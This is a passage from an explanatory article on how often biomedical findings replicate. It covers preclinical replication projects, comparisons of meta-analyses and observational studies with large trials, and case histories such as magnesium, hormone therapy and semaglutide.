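The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology aimed to provide the detail that the companies had withheld. Its organisers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, and reviewers approved each protocol and analysis plan before the work began. They completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. The first obstacle was missing information. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan sample sizes were publicly accessible for just 4 of the 193 experiments.

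The 50 experiments produced 158 separate effects, because some experiments measured more than one outcome, such as tumour size and survival. The original authors had interpreted 136 of these effects as positive, and about 79% of those pointed in the same direction when repeated. Of the 97 positive effects whose statistical significance could be assessed numerically, 42 (43%) were significant in the same direction and 7 were significant in the opposite direction. If the original and repeated experiments were statistically consistent, about 87% should have been significant in the original direction, given the power of the repeats, so small samples in the repeats explain only a little of the shortfall.

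The median effect also fell by 85%, from 2.96 standard deviations in the original experiments to 0.43 in the repeats. Experiments with larger original effects still tended to show larger effects when repeated, which would not happen if all of the findings were noise.

By the significance criterion, 12% of animal experiments replicated, compared with 54% of the others. The animal experiments had smaller original effects, with a median of 1.61 standard deviations compared with 3.65, and effects in both groups shrank by roughly the same proportion. The shrunken animal effects were therefore more likely to be too small for a repeat to detect. In this sample, the size of the original effect predicted replication better than whether the experiment used animals did.

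The project provides less evidence about the opposite mistake, missing a real effect. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, liken preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that selects ideas for clinical testing. They conclude that it currently selects many findings that don't replicate, but they also want to know how well it detects real effects. The project could test only 15 numerical null findings for significance, and 4 of them were significant when repeated.

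### The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative

Bayer, Amgen and the cancer project all started from papers that had attracted attention. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, sampled more ordinary research. Its coordinating team searched for life sciences articles published between 1998 and 2017 by mainly Brazilian authors, and concentrated on three common methods:

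- the MTT assay, which uses a dye to estimate how many cultured cells are alive;
- RT-PCR, which measures the activity of a gene;
- the elevated plus maze, which assesses anxiety in rodents by how much they avoid the maze's open arms.

The team took the first statistically significant comparison between two groups in each suitable article. The result had to appear in the title or abstract, the materials had to be commercially available, and the estimated cost could not exceed about $1,300 per replication.

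The project planned for three laboratories to repeat each of 60 experiments. Each laboratory received a protocol drawn from the original article and filled in any details the article omitted. The laboratories did not know the original results or who had published them. They registered their protocols in advance and chose sample sizes that should have given each replication 95% power to detect the original effect. Of the 180 planned replications, 56 laboratories carried out 143. A validation committee, which judged the methods without seeing the results, excluded 53 of them, leaving 90 valid replications of 45 experiments for the primary analysis. According to eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, an interview with the coordinators, the project cost about $208,000.

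The team had fixed five criteria for success in advance:

- The original estimate fell within the 95% prediction interval from the replications in 17 of the 39 experiments that had more than one replication (44%).
- At least half of the laboratories considered their replication successful in 19 of the 45 experiments (42%).
- The combined estimate from the replications fell within the original 95% confidence interval in 13 experiments (29%).
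- At least half of the replications were statistically significant in 10 experiments (22%).
- The combined replications were statistically significant in the original direction in 9 experiments (20%).

Many laboratories judged their own success loosely, for example by accepting any effect in the same direction as the original. The team also recalculated the rate using many combinations of criteria, sets of experiments and statistical methods. The results ranged from 0 to 78%, with a median of 25% and half of them between 19% and 33%. The 20% figure is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of 45 experiments. If they were a random sample, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 34%.

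The combined effect was smaller than the original in 41 of the 45 experiments. The median relative difference between the treated and control groups was 80% in the originals and 8% in the replications. Significant reversals of direction were rare, at 2 of the 45, but only 11 experiments gave a significant combined result in either direction.

Researchers' forecasts helped to predict which experiments would replicate, but few features of the original articles did. Journal and university rankings did not help. Findings from senior authors who published more papers replicated somewhat less well, but the team tested many possible predictors, so this association could easily be due to chance.

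| Record | Findings tested | How they were selected | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer, 2011 | 67 projects | Published drug targets of interest to the company, mostly in cancer | Scientists judged the published data completely in line with their own | 20% to 25% |
| Amgen, 2012 | 53 papers | "Landmark" papers with novel claims | Company scientists confirmed the finding | 11% |
| Cancer biology project, 2021 | 97 positive effects from 19 papers | High-impact cancer papers | Significant in the same direction | 43% |
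| Brazilian project, 2026 | 45 experiments | Significant results from Brazilian articles using three common methods | Combined replications significant in the same direction | 20% |
| Brazilian project, 2026 | 39 experiments with several replications | As above | Original estimate within the replications' prediction interval | 44% |

Even the two open projects are hard to rank. By the same criterion, the replication rate was 43% in the cancer project and 20% in the Brazilian one, but the cancer figure's 95% confidence interval runs from 25% to 62% and overlaps the Brazilian interval. The Brazilian replications also had less statistical power than their organisers intended.

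### Limits of the Brazilian figures

The team selected only significant results, so the winner's curse was bound to cause some shrinkage, but a fall from 80% to 8% is a lot to attribute to that alone. A barely significant estimate is ten times too large only if the true effect is about a fifth of the standard error. A study of such an effect has about a 5.5% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if there is no effect. So chance and selection can explain a typical shrinkage of this size only if many of the original experiments were testing effects close to zero. Otherwise, something else must have differed in the original work or the replications.

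The replications were also much noisier than expected. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was typically 82% higher than in the originals, and almost four times as high in the RT-PCR experiments. This lowered the replications' power and so reduced the rates based on significance, but it raised the rate based on the prediction-interval criterion, which is easier to meet when replications are noisy. When the team kept only the 35 experiments whose combined replications had at least 80% power, the share that was significant in the original direction rose from 20% to 26%, and the share within the prediction interval fell from 44% to 38%. Low power therefore doesn't fully explain the low replication rate.

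Nobody knows why the original results varied so much less. The replicating laboratories may have been worse at controlling technical errors. The original researchers may also have understated the variation, for example by dropping outliers, mislabelling error bars or treating repeated measurements of one batch of cells as separate experiments.

That last problem also affected the replications. Of the 53 that the committee excluded, 12 had used an inadequate experimental unit, such as cells that were not independent enough to count separately. Another 18 had departed too far from the protocol, 9 had too small a sample, 6 lacked documentation, 2 had uninterpretable results, and 6 had several of these problems. The 53 exclusions made up more than a third of the 143 replications, but including them left the replication rates much the same. The team suggests that the flaws biased results in both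 directions. A departure from the protocol may hide a real effect, while too little biological variation between samples may make a false one look significant.

The laboratories also had little opportunity to practise. They departed from the registered protocol at least once in 95% of the replications, often because cells did not grow as the article described or because the COVID-19 pandemic had closed the laboratory. The team calls its approach a "one-shot" design, in contrast to "best-shot" attempts, in which researchers adjust the method until it works. A one-shot design probably underestimates how many findings a persistent laboratory could reproduce, while best-shot attempts may overestimate it, since researchers may adjust the method until they get the answer they expect. Amgen's procedure was closer to best-shot but had the lowest replication rate of the four, which suggests that its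 choice of novel papers mattered a great deal.

A failed replication also applies to only one comparison. The team repeated the first significant result in each article, which sometimes came from a preliminary experiment or a low dose, so the article's main conclusion might still be correct.

### The original paper or the laboratory

When one laboratory fails to repeat another's result, either could have made an error, or the effect could differ between them. The Brazilian design helps separate these explanations because several laboratories repeated the same experiment. If the original were just one more result from the same pool of laboratories, it should differ from the replications by about as much as they differ from each other.

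The gap between the original effect and a replication's, measured as the ratio of the larger to the smaller, was typically 1.21 times the gap between two replications. If two replications differed by a factor of 1.5, for example, the original would differ from a replication by a factor of about 1.8. So part of the failure to replicate is specific to the published experiments, but much of the disagreement was between the replicating laboratories.

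The pattern varied by method:

- In the maze experiments the ratio was 1.55, power was usually adequate, and non-significant replications tended to be close to zero. The original results were probably false positives, or they held only under narrow conditions.
- In the RT-PCR experiments the ratio was 1.36, but this could easily be due to chance. High variation in the replications probably explains some of the failures.
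- In the MTT experiments the ratio was only 1.12, and again could be due to chance, so there is little sign that the originals stood apart.

The figure of 1.21 can't be converted into a percentage of failures attributable to the original papers. The team selected only the originals for significance, which would widen the first gap even if the original researchers had made no mistakes. The replications were also more alike than unrelated studies would be, because the coordinating team drafted the initial protocols and supplied many of the materials. Both make the originals look more exceptional than they were. But the replicating laboratories had no incentive to find a particular result and didn't know what the original had found, yet their results still varied widely. The coordinators attribute part of the failure to the technical difficulty of the experiments.

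### Animal experiments in several laboratories

Other work on animals shows how much a single laboratory's result can depend on local conditions. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, used data from 440 studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer in animals. One treatment was cooling, which reduced the brain damage from a stroke by about 48% on average across 50 studies. The team simulated new experiments with 24 animals each, drawing the results from the published data of either one randomly chosen laboratory or several.

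The 95% confidence interval from a single laboratory included the average effect only 48% of the time. With the same 24 animals spread over two laboratories, this rose to 73%, and over four laboratories to 87%. Using more animals in a single laboratory lowered the percentage, because it narrowed the interval around that laboratory's own effect, which might be far from the average. Laboratories usually keep their animals as uniform as possible in breed, housing and care. Voelkl and colleagues argue that this uniformity makes each result more precise but also more specific to the laboratory that produced it.

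A single-laboratory experiment still detected a significant effect of cooling 82% of the time. Variation between laboratories can easily make two estimates of a large effect differ, but it is less likely to make the effect disappear. In the cancer project, roughly allowing for this variation lowered the expected share of significant repeats only from 87% to 85%, about twice the 43% that the project found. The simulations may also exaggerate the variation between laboratories, since the published studies also differed in species and method, and some will have been biased.

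*A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* (Hunniford, Grudniewicz and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 animal studies, each carried out jointly by several laboratories, with 100 single-laboratory studies of the same treatments and diseases. Effects were 0.72 standard deviations larger in the single-laboratory studies (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1). The joint studies typically involved four laboratories and 111 animals, and more often used safeguards such as random assignment and blinding. Any of these differences could explain the gap, as could publication bias among the single-laboratory studies.

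Research since 2025 has mostly examined how to run such joint studies and has produced few new replication rates. One exception is *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, from 2025, in which three sites each ran experiments on a sawfly, a grasshopper and a beetle. The replicates reproduced the overall statistical result in 83% of cases and the overall effect size in 66%. These rates are far higher than the Brazilian ones, but they aren't directly comparable, because the insect study measured agreement among coordinated experiments, whereas the Brazilian project tested published results chosen because they were significant.

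In Germany, 17 publicly funded projects have tried to confirm earlier findings from animal research, each in at least two laboratories. Rotter, Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues (2026) report in *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* that, during the first four years, established protocols sometimes failed unexpectedly when a partner laboratory tried them, and laboratories differed in equipment, training and animal housing. *Data Analysis Planning and Reporting for Confirmatory Multi‐Lab Preclinical Trials*, a tutorial from 2026, cites evidence that results vary more with the laboratory than with the site where the mice were bred. Buying mice from the original team's breeder therefore removes only a small part of the difference between laboratories.

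### Findings with several studies behind them

Nearly all of these rates estimate how often a new experiment agrees with a single published result that was significant and often surprising. When several studies already agree, the chance that the next one will too should usually be higher than these rates.

Prinz and colleagues at Bayer found that the chance of reproducing a result did not correlate significantly with the number of publications on the drug target or the number of independent groups that had written them. This is one of the few direct observations of whether more published support makes a finding more likely to replicate, but they gave no figures, and with 67 projects they could have missed a moderate correlation. Publications on the same target also do not necessarily repeat the same experiment. Some of the papers whose findings Amgen failed to reproduce had led to hundreds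 of further publications that built on the original observation without trying to confirm or refute it. Such a literature may look like a long run of agreeing studies even though nobody has tested the central finding twice.

The Brazilian project repeated most experiments more than once, so it could in principle show whether a finding that replicates once will do so again. Of its 90 replications, 17 (19%) were significant in the original direction. If every replication had the same 19% chance, about 12 of the 45 experiments would have at least half of their replications significant. If 19% of the experiments always replicated and the rest never did, 8 or 9 would. The actual number was 10, which fits either pattern. The coordinators have said that they would now plan five or six replications of each experiment, even if that meant covering fewer experiments. They want to allow for losses, but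 the extra replications would also give a much better idea of how far one successful replication predicts the next.

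## How well bodies of clinical studies predicted the next large trial

The laboratory projects mostly started from single published findings. In clinical medicine, a large trial often follows a series of smaller studies of the same treatment, so researchers can pool the smaller studies and check how well they predicted the large trial's result. Since the 1990s, several groups have done this for dozens of treatments at a time.

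### Three comparisons from the 1990s

Villar, Carroli and Belizán (1995), in *Predictive ability of meta-analyses of randomised controlled trials*, removed the largest trial from each of 30 Cochrane meta-analyses of treatments in pregnancy and childbirth, pooled the remaining trials, and compared the two results. The results agreed in direction for 24 of the 30 topics, and in both direction and statistical significance for 18.

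Cappelleri, Ioannidis and colleagues (1996), in *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials*, compared large trials with smaller ones in the same meta-analysis. With random-effects methods, the two agreed in 90% of 79 meta-analyses when "large" meant at least 1,000 patients, and in 82% of 61 when it was defined by a calculation of statistical power. Fixed-effect methods, which ignore real variation between studies, gave twice as many disagreements. Cappelleri and colleagues found a plausible explanation for 10 of the 15 disagreements, most often that patients in the large and small trials had different underlying risks. It would have been harder to use such explanations to predict the disagreements in advance.

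In *Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (1997), LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues collected trials of at least 1,000 patients that four leading medical journals had published between 1991 and 1994, then looked for earlier meta-analyses of the same treatment in similar patients. They compared 40 outcomes across 12 trials and 19 meta-analyses. They concluded that, without the large trials, the meta-analyses would have led doctors to adopt an ineffective treatment in 32% of cases and to reject a useful one in 33%.

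The results of Cappelleri and colleagues and those of LeLorier and colleagues look much more alike when sorted by the criterion for agreement, although the first group seems to describe a reliable method and the second an unreliable one.

| Comparison | Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Villar and colleagues | Same direction | 80% (24 of 30) |
| LeLorier and colleagues | Same direction | 80% (32 of 40) |
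| Villar and colleagues | Same direction and same verdict on significance | 60% (18 of 30) |
| LeLorier and colleagues | Same verdict on significance | 68% (27 of 40) |
| Cappelleri and colleagues | Estimates differ by no more than chance would explain | 82% to 90% |
| LeLorier and colleagues | Estimates differ by no more than chance would explain | 88% (35 of 40) |

The claim that meta-analyses are wrong a third of the time comes from checking whether they agreed with later large trials on statistical significance. This is a strict test, because two studies with 80% power disagree on significance about a third of the time by chance alone. Such mismatches are rarer when the treatment does nothing, so chance may not explain all 13 that LeLorier and colleagues found. But the meta-analysis and the trial did not give significant results in opposite directions in any of the 40 comparisons, and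 LeLorier and colleagues acknowledged that their measure overstates the statistical disagreement.

In their figures, the large trial was significantly positive in 13 of 19 cases (68%) when the meta-analysis was, and in 7 of 21 (33%) when it was not. A favourable large trial was therefore about twice as likely after a favourable meta-analysis. The 68% is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 46% to 85%), and several of the outcomes came from the same trials.

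Ioannidis, Cappelleri and Lau (1998), in *Issues in comparisons between meta-analyses and large trials*, looked for other reasons why the comparisons had reached different conclusions. Collecting trials from influential journals, as LeLorier and colleagues did, turns up more disagreements because those journals may prefer trials that contradict earlier evidence. Starting from existing meta-analyses has the opposite bias, because reviewers may prefer to pool trials that resemble each other. Including secondary outcomes also increased disagreement. Ioannidis and colleagues put the rate of disagreement at 10% to 23% when they took account of both the size and the uncertainty of the effects.

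All of these comparisons treat the large trial as the correct answer, but large trials also disagree with each other. *Discrepancies among megatrials* (Furukawa, Streiner and Hori, 2000) found 289 pairs of trials in the Cochrane Library that each had more than 1,000 participants and tested the same treatment for the same outcome in the same kind of patient. The two results were statistically compatible in 73% of the pairs. Large trials disagree partly because they are precise, so even modest real differences between settings show up as significant. A meta-analysis of small trials can't be expected to predict a large trial much better than another large trial does, and 73% is no better than the agreement in the table.

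### Trials with more than 10,000 participants

Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*. They searched a trial registry for randomised trials with more than 10,000 participants, excluding vaccine trials and trials that randomised groups rather than individuals, and found the most recent meta-analysis that included each one. This gave 82 mega-trials, 64 of them on cardiovascular outcomes.

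For each topic, they divided the odds ratio from the mega-trials by the odds ratio from the smaller trials. A ratio of 1 means the two agree, and a ratio above 1 means the smaller trials were more favourable to the treatment. The average was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04) across 35 comparisons of the mega-trials' main outcomes, and also 1.00 across 26 comparisons of deaths from any cause. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 35 comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce.

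This agreement is better than in the 1990s, but the smaller trials were often large themselves. They had a median of 1,639 participants, and in seven of the 35 comparisons they had more participants in total than the mega-trials. Some also came after the mega-trial, so they could not have been used to predict it.

A forecaster would have had only the earlier trials, which gave more favorable results. When Kastrati and colleagues kept only smaller trials published up to the year of the first mega-trial, the ratio rose to 1.05 (1.01 to 1.10) for the main outcome. For deaths it was 1.03 (0.98 to 1.09), which is compatible with no difference. A 5% gap can matter because the benefits are often small. If the early trials gave an odds ratio of 0.90, the mega-trial would be expected to give about 0.945, so nearly half of the apparent benefit would disappear.

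The early small trials were also about 10% more favourable than the small trials that followed the mega-trial (ratio 1.10, 1.04 to 1.18). Kastrati and colleagues suggest that the mega-trials corrected inflated early results and were so influential that later investigators produced results more in line with them. If so, agreement among studies published after a famous trial is weaker evidence than it looks.

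Most of the 120 mega-trials that Kastrati and colleagues examined did not find a significant benefit. For the main outcome, 41 had a significant result, and 33 of those favoured the treatment. For deaths from any cause, 22 had a significant result, and 18 of those favoured the treatment. Seventeen of the trials were designed only to show that a new treatment was no worse than another. Fifteen of them showed this, and the other two found the new treatment significantly better.

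The 28% success rate applies to treatments that were chosen for mega-trials, not to all treatments with good early results. Nobody recruits 10,000 people to test a treatment that doctors already trust, and a treatment that fails in its early trials seldom gets that far. As an invented example, suppose that 100 treatments have promising small trials and 60 of them work. If the evidence for 40 of those 60 is so strong that nobody runs a mega-trial, the mega-trials will test the remaining 60 treatments, and only 20 of them, or a third, will work. Nobody knows how strong the selection is in practice.

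### When the earlier trials are very small

The gap is wider where the earlier trials were small and hurried. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes*, divided 221 randomised trials from 25 meta-analyses into 46 large and 175 small ones, with medians of 1,374 and 126 participants. Zhang, Xu and Ni (2013), in *Small studies may overestimate the effect sizes in critical care meta-analyses*, compared effects on deaths in large and small trials from 27 meta-analyses of intensive care, counting a trial as large if it had at least 100 patients per group. Both teams divided the odds ratios in the opposite order to Kastrati and colleagues, so the table converts their results to the scale Kastrati and colleagues used.

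| Comparison | Large trials | Ratio, all smaller trials | Ratio, smaller trials up to the year of the first large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kastrati and colleagues | More than 10,000 participants | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) | 1.05 (1.01 to 1.10) |
| Kim and colleagues | Largest trials on each topic | 1.18 (1.05 to 1.32) | 1.23 (1.05 to 1.47) |
| Zhang and colleagues | At least 100 patients per group | 1.67 (1.47 to 1.89) | Not calculated |

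Small trials of two COVID-19 treatments suggested a reduction in deaths that larger trials did not find. In 29 small trials of convalescent plasma, which is blood plasma from people who have recovered, the pooled ratio for deaths was 0.78 (0.65 to 0.93), where 1 means no effect. In nine larger trials it was 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04). For the gout drug colchicine, the ratio was 0.78 in 16 small trials and 1.01 in four large ones. For corticosteroids, which do save lives in severe COVID-19, it was 0.91 in the small trials and 0.89 in the large one. The two treatments with no visible benefit in large trials therefore looked better in small trials than the one that worked.

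The COVID-19 average depends heavily on a few topics. The ratio was about 1.11 for deaths alone, and the gap for antiviral and anti-inflammatory drugs was small enough to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues classified trials as large or small partly by judgement, although fixed cut-offs gave similar results.

In intensive care, 82% of the large trials but only 51% of the small ones described an adequate way of hiding the next patient's treatment from the doctors enrolling patients. Large trials were also more often blinded and more often analysed every patient in their assigned group. Poor methods probably explain part of the gap, but differences in these methods did not explain why it varied between topics. The gap was much wider where the trials' results were inconsistent (a ratio of about 2.2) than where they were consistent (about 1.3), though even consistent sets of small trials were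 too optimistic.

### How far a pooled estimate moves as trials accumulate

Ioannidis and Lau (2001), in *Evolution of treatment effects over time*, followed 60 treatments (45 in pregnancy and newborn care and 15 for heart attacks) and recalculated the pooled odds ratio each time new trials appeared. They then measured how much it changed with each update, according to how many patients the earlier trials had included.

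After 500 patients, the pooled odds ratio could move to between 0.6 and 1.7 times its value in the immediate future, so an estimate of 0.70 could end up anywhere between 0.42 and 1.19. After 2,000 patients, the range was 0.74 to 1.35 times in pregnancy and newborn care and 0.83 to 1.21 times for heart attacks. An estimate of 0.70 for a heart attack treatment would therefore probably stay between 0.58 and 0.85. These figures describe the pooled average, which still includes all the old trials, so the result of the next trial alone can differ by more.

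Seven treatments had unusually large early swings. In three of them, magnesium for heart attacks and calcium and antiplatelet drugs for pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy), a mega-trial later contradicted the meta-analysis. In the other four, a large early effect faded as more data arrived. Unstable estimates may therefore be a warning sign, although three contradictions are too few to show how reliable that sign is. Reversals were less common in psychiatry. *Effect sizes in cumulative meta-analyses of mental health randomized trials* covered 100 meta-analyses, of which eight reached statistical significance at some point and later lost it.

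A statistically significant first trial is a better guide to the final result than these reversals suggest. Tam, Tang and colleagues (2014), in *How Often Does an Individual Trial Agree with Its Corresponding Meta-Analysis?*, compared the first trial on each of 647 topics with the final pooled result. When the first trial was significant, the pooled result was in the same direction 99% of the time and significant in that direction 84% of the time. When the first trial was not significant, the pooled result was also not significant only 58% of the time.

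The first trial is part of the pool, which inflates the agreement. Agreement was still 83% for topics with eight or more trials, so that can't be the whole explanation. However, publication bias or any other flaw that affects both the first trial and the later ones would also make them agree. Tam and colleagues concluded that doctors could cautiously act on a significant first trial when a disease is urgent and has no other treatment. COVID-19 was such a case, and the small trials were a poor guide.

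### Magnesium after a heart attack, and calcium in pregnancy

Doctors had reason to think that intravenous magnesium might prevent dangerous heart rhythms after a heart attack. In 1991 a meta-analysis of seven small trials with 1,266 patients put the risk of death with magnesium at 0.48 times the risk without it (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.88), according to *Which meta-analyses are conclusive?* (Nüesch and Jüni, 2008). In 1992 a larger British trial, LIMIT-2, randomised 2,316 patients and found about a quarter fewer deaths with magnesium. An updated meta-analysis in 1993 led to a call, quoted in the 1995 *BMJ* editorial *Misleading meta-analysis*, to introduce magnesium without delay as an "effective, safe, simple and inexpensive" treatment.

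A far larger trial, *ISIS 4* (1995), randomised about 58,000 patients to magnesium or no magnesium, and tested two other drugs in the same patients. The odds of death were 6% higher with magnesium. That difference was not significant, but the trial ruled out anything like a halving of deaths.

LeLorier and colleagues listed magnesium as one of six topics where the meta-analysis and the large trial agreed very well. They collected only trials published by the end of 1994, so they did not include ISIS-4. The magnesium case suggests that a large trial can be wrong even when it confirms the small ones.

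Publication bias was one cause of the failure. Cochrane's *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction* reports that some trials with unfavourable results had gone unpublished. The original estimate also rested on fewer than 100 deaths, compared with more than 4,000 in ISIS-4, so the winner's curse was severe.

Supporters of magnesium reasonably objected that ISIS-4 differed from the earlier trials. Most ISIS-4 patients had received clot-dissolving drugs, unlike most patients in the earlier trials, and many were given magnesium several hours after their symptoms began. If magnesium protects the heart only when it arrives before the blood supply returns, ISIS-4 would have missed the benefit. Another trial, MAGIC, tested this objection by giving magnesium early to high-risk patients. In 2002 its investigators reported death rates of 15.3% with magnesium and 15.2% with placebo among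 6,213 patients.

A series of smaller heart attack trials can get the answer right, as the trials of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, did. Tam and colleagues report that 20 trials with 6,935 patients had already shown a clear reduction in deaths before 1986. Thirteen further trials with about 30,000 patients barely changed the estimate. The first 20 trials included more than five times as many patients as the first magnesium meta-analysis.

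Whether calcium prevents pre-eclampsia took much longer to settle. By the time Ioannidis and Lau wrote, a mega-trial had already contradicted the early meta-analyses, yet a later Cochrane review still found a strong benefit. The review pooled 13 trials with 15,730 women and estimated the risk of pre-eclampsia with calcium at 0.45 times the risk without it (0.31 to 0.65). The largest trial found a reduction of only 8%, which might have been chance. The review's random-effects method gave the small trials a lot of weight because the results varied so much between trials.

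Cochrane's *Is taking calcium supplements during pregnancy an effective way* summarises the December 2025 update, which found little or no difference between calcium and placebo in six trials with 15,364 women. Four trials with more than 500 women each included 14,730 of these women and together gave strong evidence of little or no effect. The number of women had hardly changed from the earlier version, but the reviewers had excluded trials that failed a trustworthiness check or had serious flaws in method. Cochrane's *New evidence questions the benefit of calcium supplements in pregnancy* attributes the earlier conclusion largely to publication bias and the effects of small trials. When the update appeared, the World Health Organization still recommended calcium to pregnant women with low-calcium diets.

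### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The case that hormone therapy after the menopause protects against heart disease came almost entirely from observational studies, which compared women who chose to take hormones with women who did not. Magnesium and calcium, by contrast, had been tested in randomised trials from the start. By the early 1990s, pooled analyses of dozens of the hormone studies had found a 35% to 45% lower risk of coronary heart disease among users. Most of the results agreed, even though the studies came from different research groups and populations.

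A first trial, in 2,763 women who already had heart disease, found no benefit in 1998, but supporters could still argue that hormones prevent it in healthy women. The Women's Health Initiative, a US government programme, tested this by assigning 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus a progestogen or to a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms, including more breast cancer, outweighed the benefits. The rate of coronary heart disease was 29% higher with hormones (95% confidence interval 2% to 63%). In the final analysis it was 24% higher, and the lower end of the interval was at no effect. In a parallel trial of oestrogen alone, in women who had had a hysterectomy, the rate was 9% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

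The usual explanation is confounding. Women who took hormones tended to be richer, better educated and healthier than those who did not, and they saw doctors more often. Statistical adjustment removed only part of the effect of these differences. The same kinds of women chose hormones in each study, so the studies shared this bias and their agreement did not rule it out.

The way researchers counted users also contributed. Many observational studies compared current users with non-users, and most current users had already been taking hormones for years. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting, or stopped because of side effects, were missing from the comparison. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues re-analysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the most influential of the observational studies, as if it were a trial, following women from the time they began treatment. Most of the apparent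 protection disappeared. Women who started treatment had 0.96 times the rate of heart disease of women who did not (0.78 to 1.18), and 1.42 times the rate in the first two years (0.92 to 2.20).

Researchers have continued to dispute the role of timing. Women in the observational studies had usually started hormones near the menopause, whereas the average woman in the trial was 63. In a 2007 analysis that combined both hormone trials, the rate of heart disease on hormones was 0.76 times the placebo rate among women within 10 years of the menopause (0.50 to 1.16), 1.10 times among those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.28 times among those 20 or more years past it. The trend across the three groups was significant, but the trend by age was not. In a trial of 643 women reported in 2016, oestrogen slowed the thickening of artery walls in the neck when women began it within six years of the menopause,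 but not when they began it ten or more years after.

The timing hypothesis is biologically plausible and fits these results. Its weaknesses are that researchers turned to it after the main trial failed, that the estimate for younger women is compatible with no benefit, and that thinner artery walls may not mean fewer heart attacks. Heart attacks are rare among women in their early fifties, so a decisive trial would need to follow tens of thousands of them for many years. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration said it would remove the prominent warning about heart disease from hormone products, partly because of the timing argument. The trials clearly refuted the advice to give older women hormones to protect their hearts, but it is still unclear whether they refuted the observational finding about women near the menopause.

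### How often observational studies and randomised trials agree

Hormone therapy is the best-known failure of observational research, so it is a poor guide to how often such failures happen. Ioannidis, Haidich and colleagues (2001), in *Comparison of Evidence of Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, compared randomised and non-randomised studies on 45 topics. The effects were strongly correlated (0.75), and they differed by more than chance would explain on 7 topics (16%), a rate within the range for disagreements between meta-analyses and large trials. The non-randomised studies showed the larger benefit on 28 topics and the randomised ones on 11. A Cochrane review by Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero (2014) pooled 14 such comparisons and found no significant average difference.

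As with the mega-trials, agreement is worse when the studies came first. In *Agreement of treatment effects for mortality from routinely collected data and subsequent randomized trials*, Hemkens, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis (2016) found 16 observational studies that had estimated a treatment's effect on deaths before any trial did. Later trials pointed in the opposite direction in 5 of the 16. On average, the observational studies made the treatment look 31% better, measured by the ratio of odds ratios, although the interval was wide (3% to 65%). Earlier comparisons may have found closer agreement because researchers who already know a trial's result can let it influence how they analyze their data or whether they publish.

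A sample of prominent findings held up even less well. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) followed up 45 highly cited studies that had claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted 7, found weaker effects for another 7, and confirmed 20, while 11 went largely untested. Of the 6 non-randomised studies, 5 were contradicted or had exaggerated the effect, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. Six is a very small sample, and such famous studies are unusual, but they included research on hormone therapy.

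Careful design can bring observational results much closer to those of trials. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) used insurance records to imitate 32 randomised trials, copying their rules on who could enrol, which treatments to compare and when to start counting events. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, and it rose to 0.93 in the 16 cases where the records allowed a close imitation. Most of these trials compared one active drug with another for the same disease, which limits confounding because all the patients needed treatment. Women who chose hormones differed much more from those who did not. The team also selected trials that insurance records could plausibly reproduce, so observational studies probably can't match trials much more closely than this.

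### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, is a recent case where promising evidence was followed by a failed trial. A 2022 analysis pooled three randomised trials of GLP-1 receptor agonists, the class of drugs that includes semaglutide, in 15,820 diabetes patients. It found 15 cases of dementia among patients on the drugs and 32 among those on placebo. In 2024, a study of the health records of more than a million Americans with diabetes found that those who started semaglutide were 40% to 70% less likely to receive a first diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease than those who started other diabetes drugs.

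The manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, ran two trials, evoke and evoke+, with 3,808 people who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease. In November 2025 it reported that semaglutide had not slowed their decline over two years, although some biological markers of the disease had improved slightly.

This case only partly resembles hormone therapy. The earlier studies mostly examined whether the drug lowered the chance of developing dementia in people with diabetes who did not have it. The two trials tested whether the drug slowed the disease in people who were already ill. A treatment might do one and not the other, for instance if the damage begins many years before the symptoms. So no number of further studies of people with diabetes would have settled whether the drug slowed the disease.

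The earlier evidence was also weaker than it looked. The pooled trials were not designed to study dementia and recorded only 47 cases, so their estimate was as prone to the winner's curse as the early magnesium results. The health records are open to the same confounding as the hormone studies, since doctors may be less likely to start a new weight-loss drug in a patient whose memory is failing. Evoke and evoke+ are strong evidence against using semaglutide to treat early Alzheimer's disease. Finding out whether it lowers the risk of dementia in people with diabetes would take a long randomised trial in that group, with dementia as a planned outcome.

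## Which replication rate applies to a given body of studies

Replication rates in biomedicine range from 11% for Amgen's landmark papers to about 90% for some comparisons of small and large trials. Someone who wants a base rate for the sixth blood pressure trial has to choose among them, and the forecast depends heavily on the choice.

### The reference class problem

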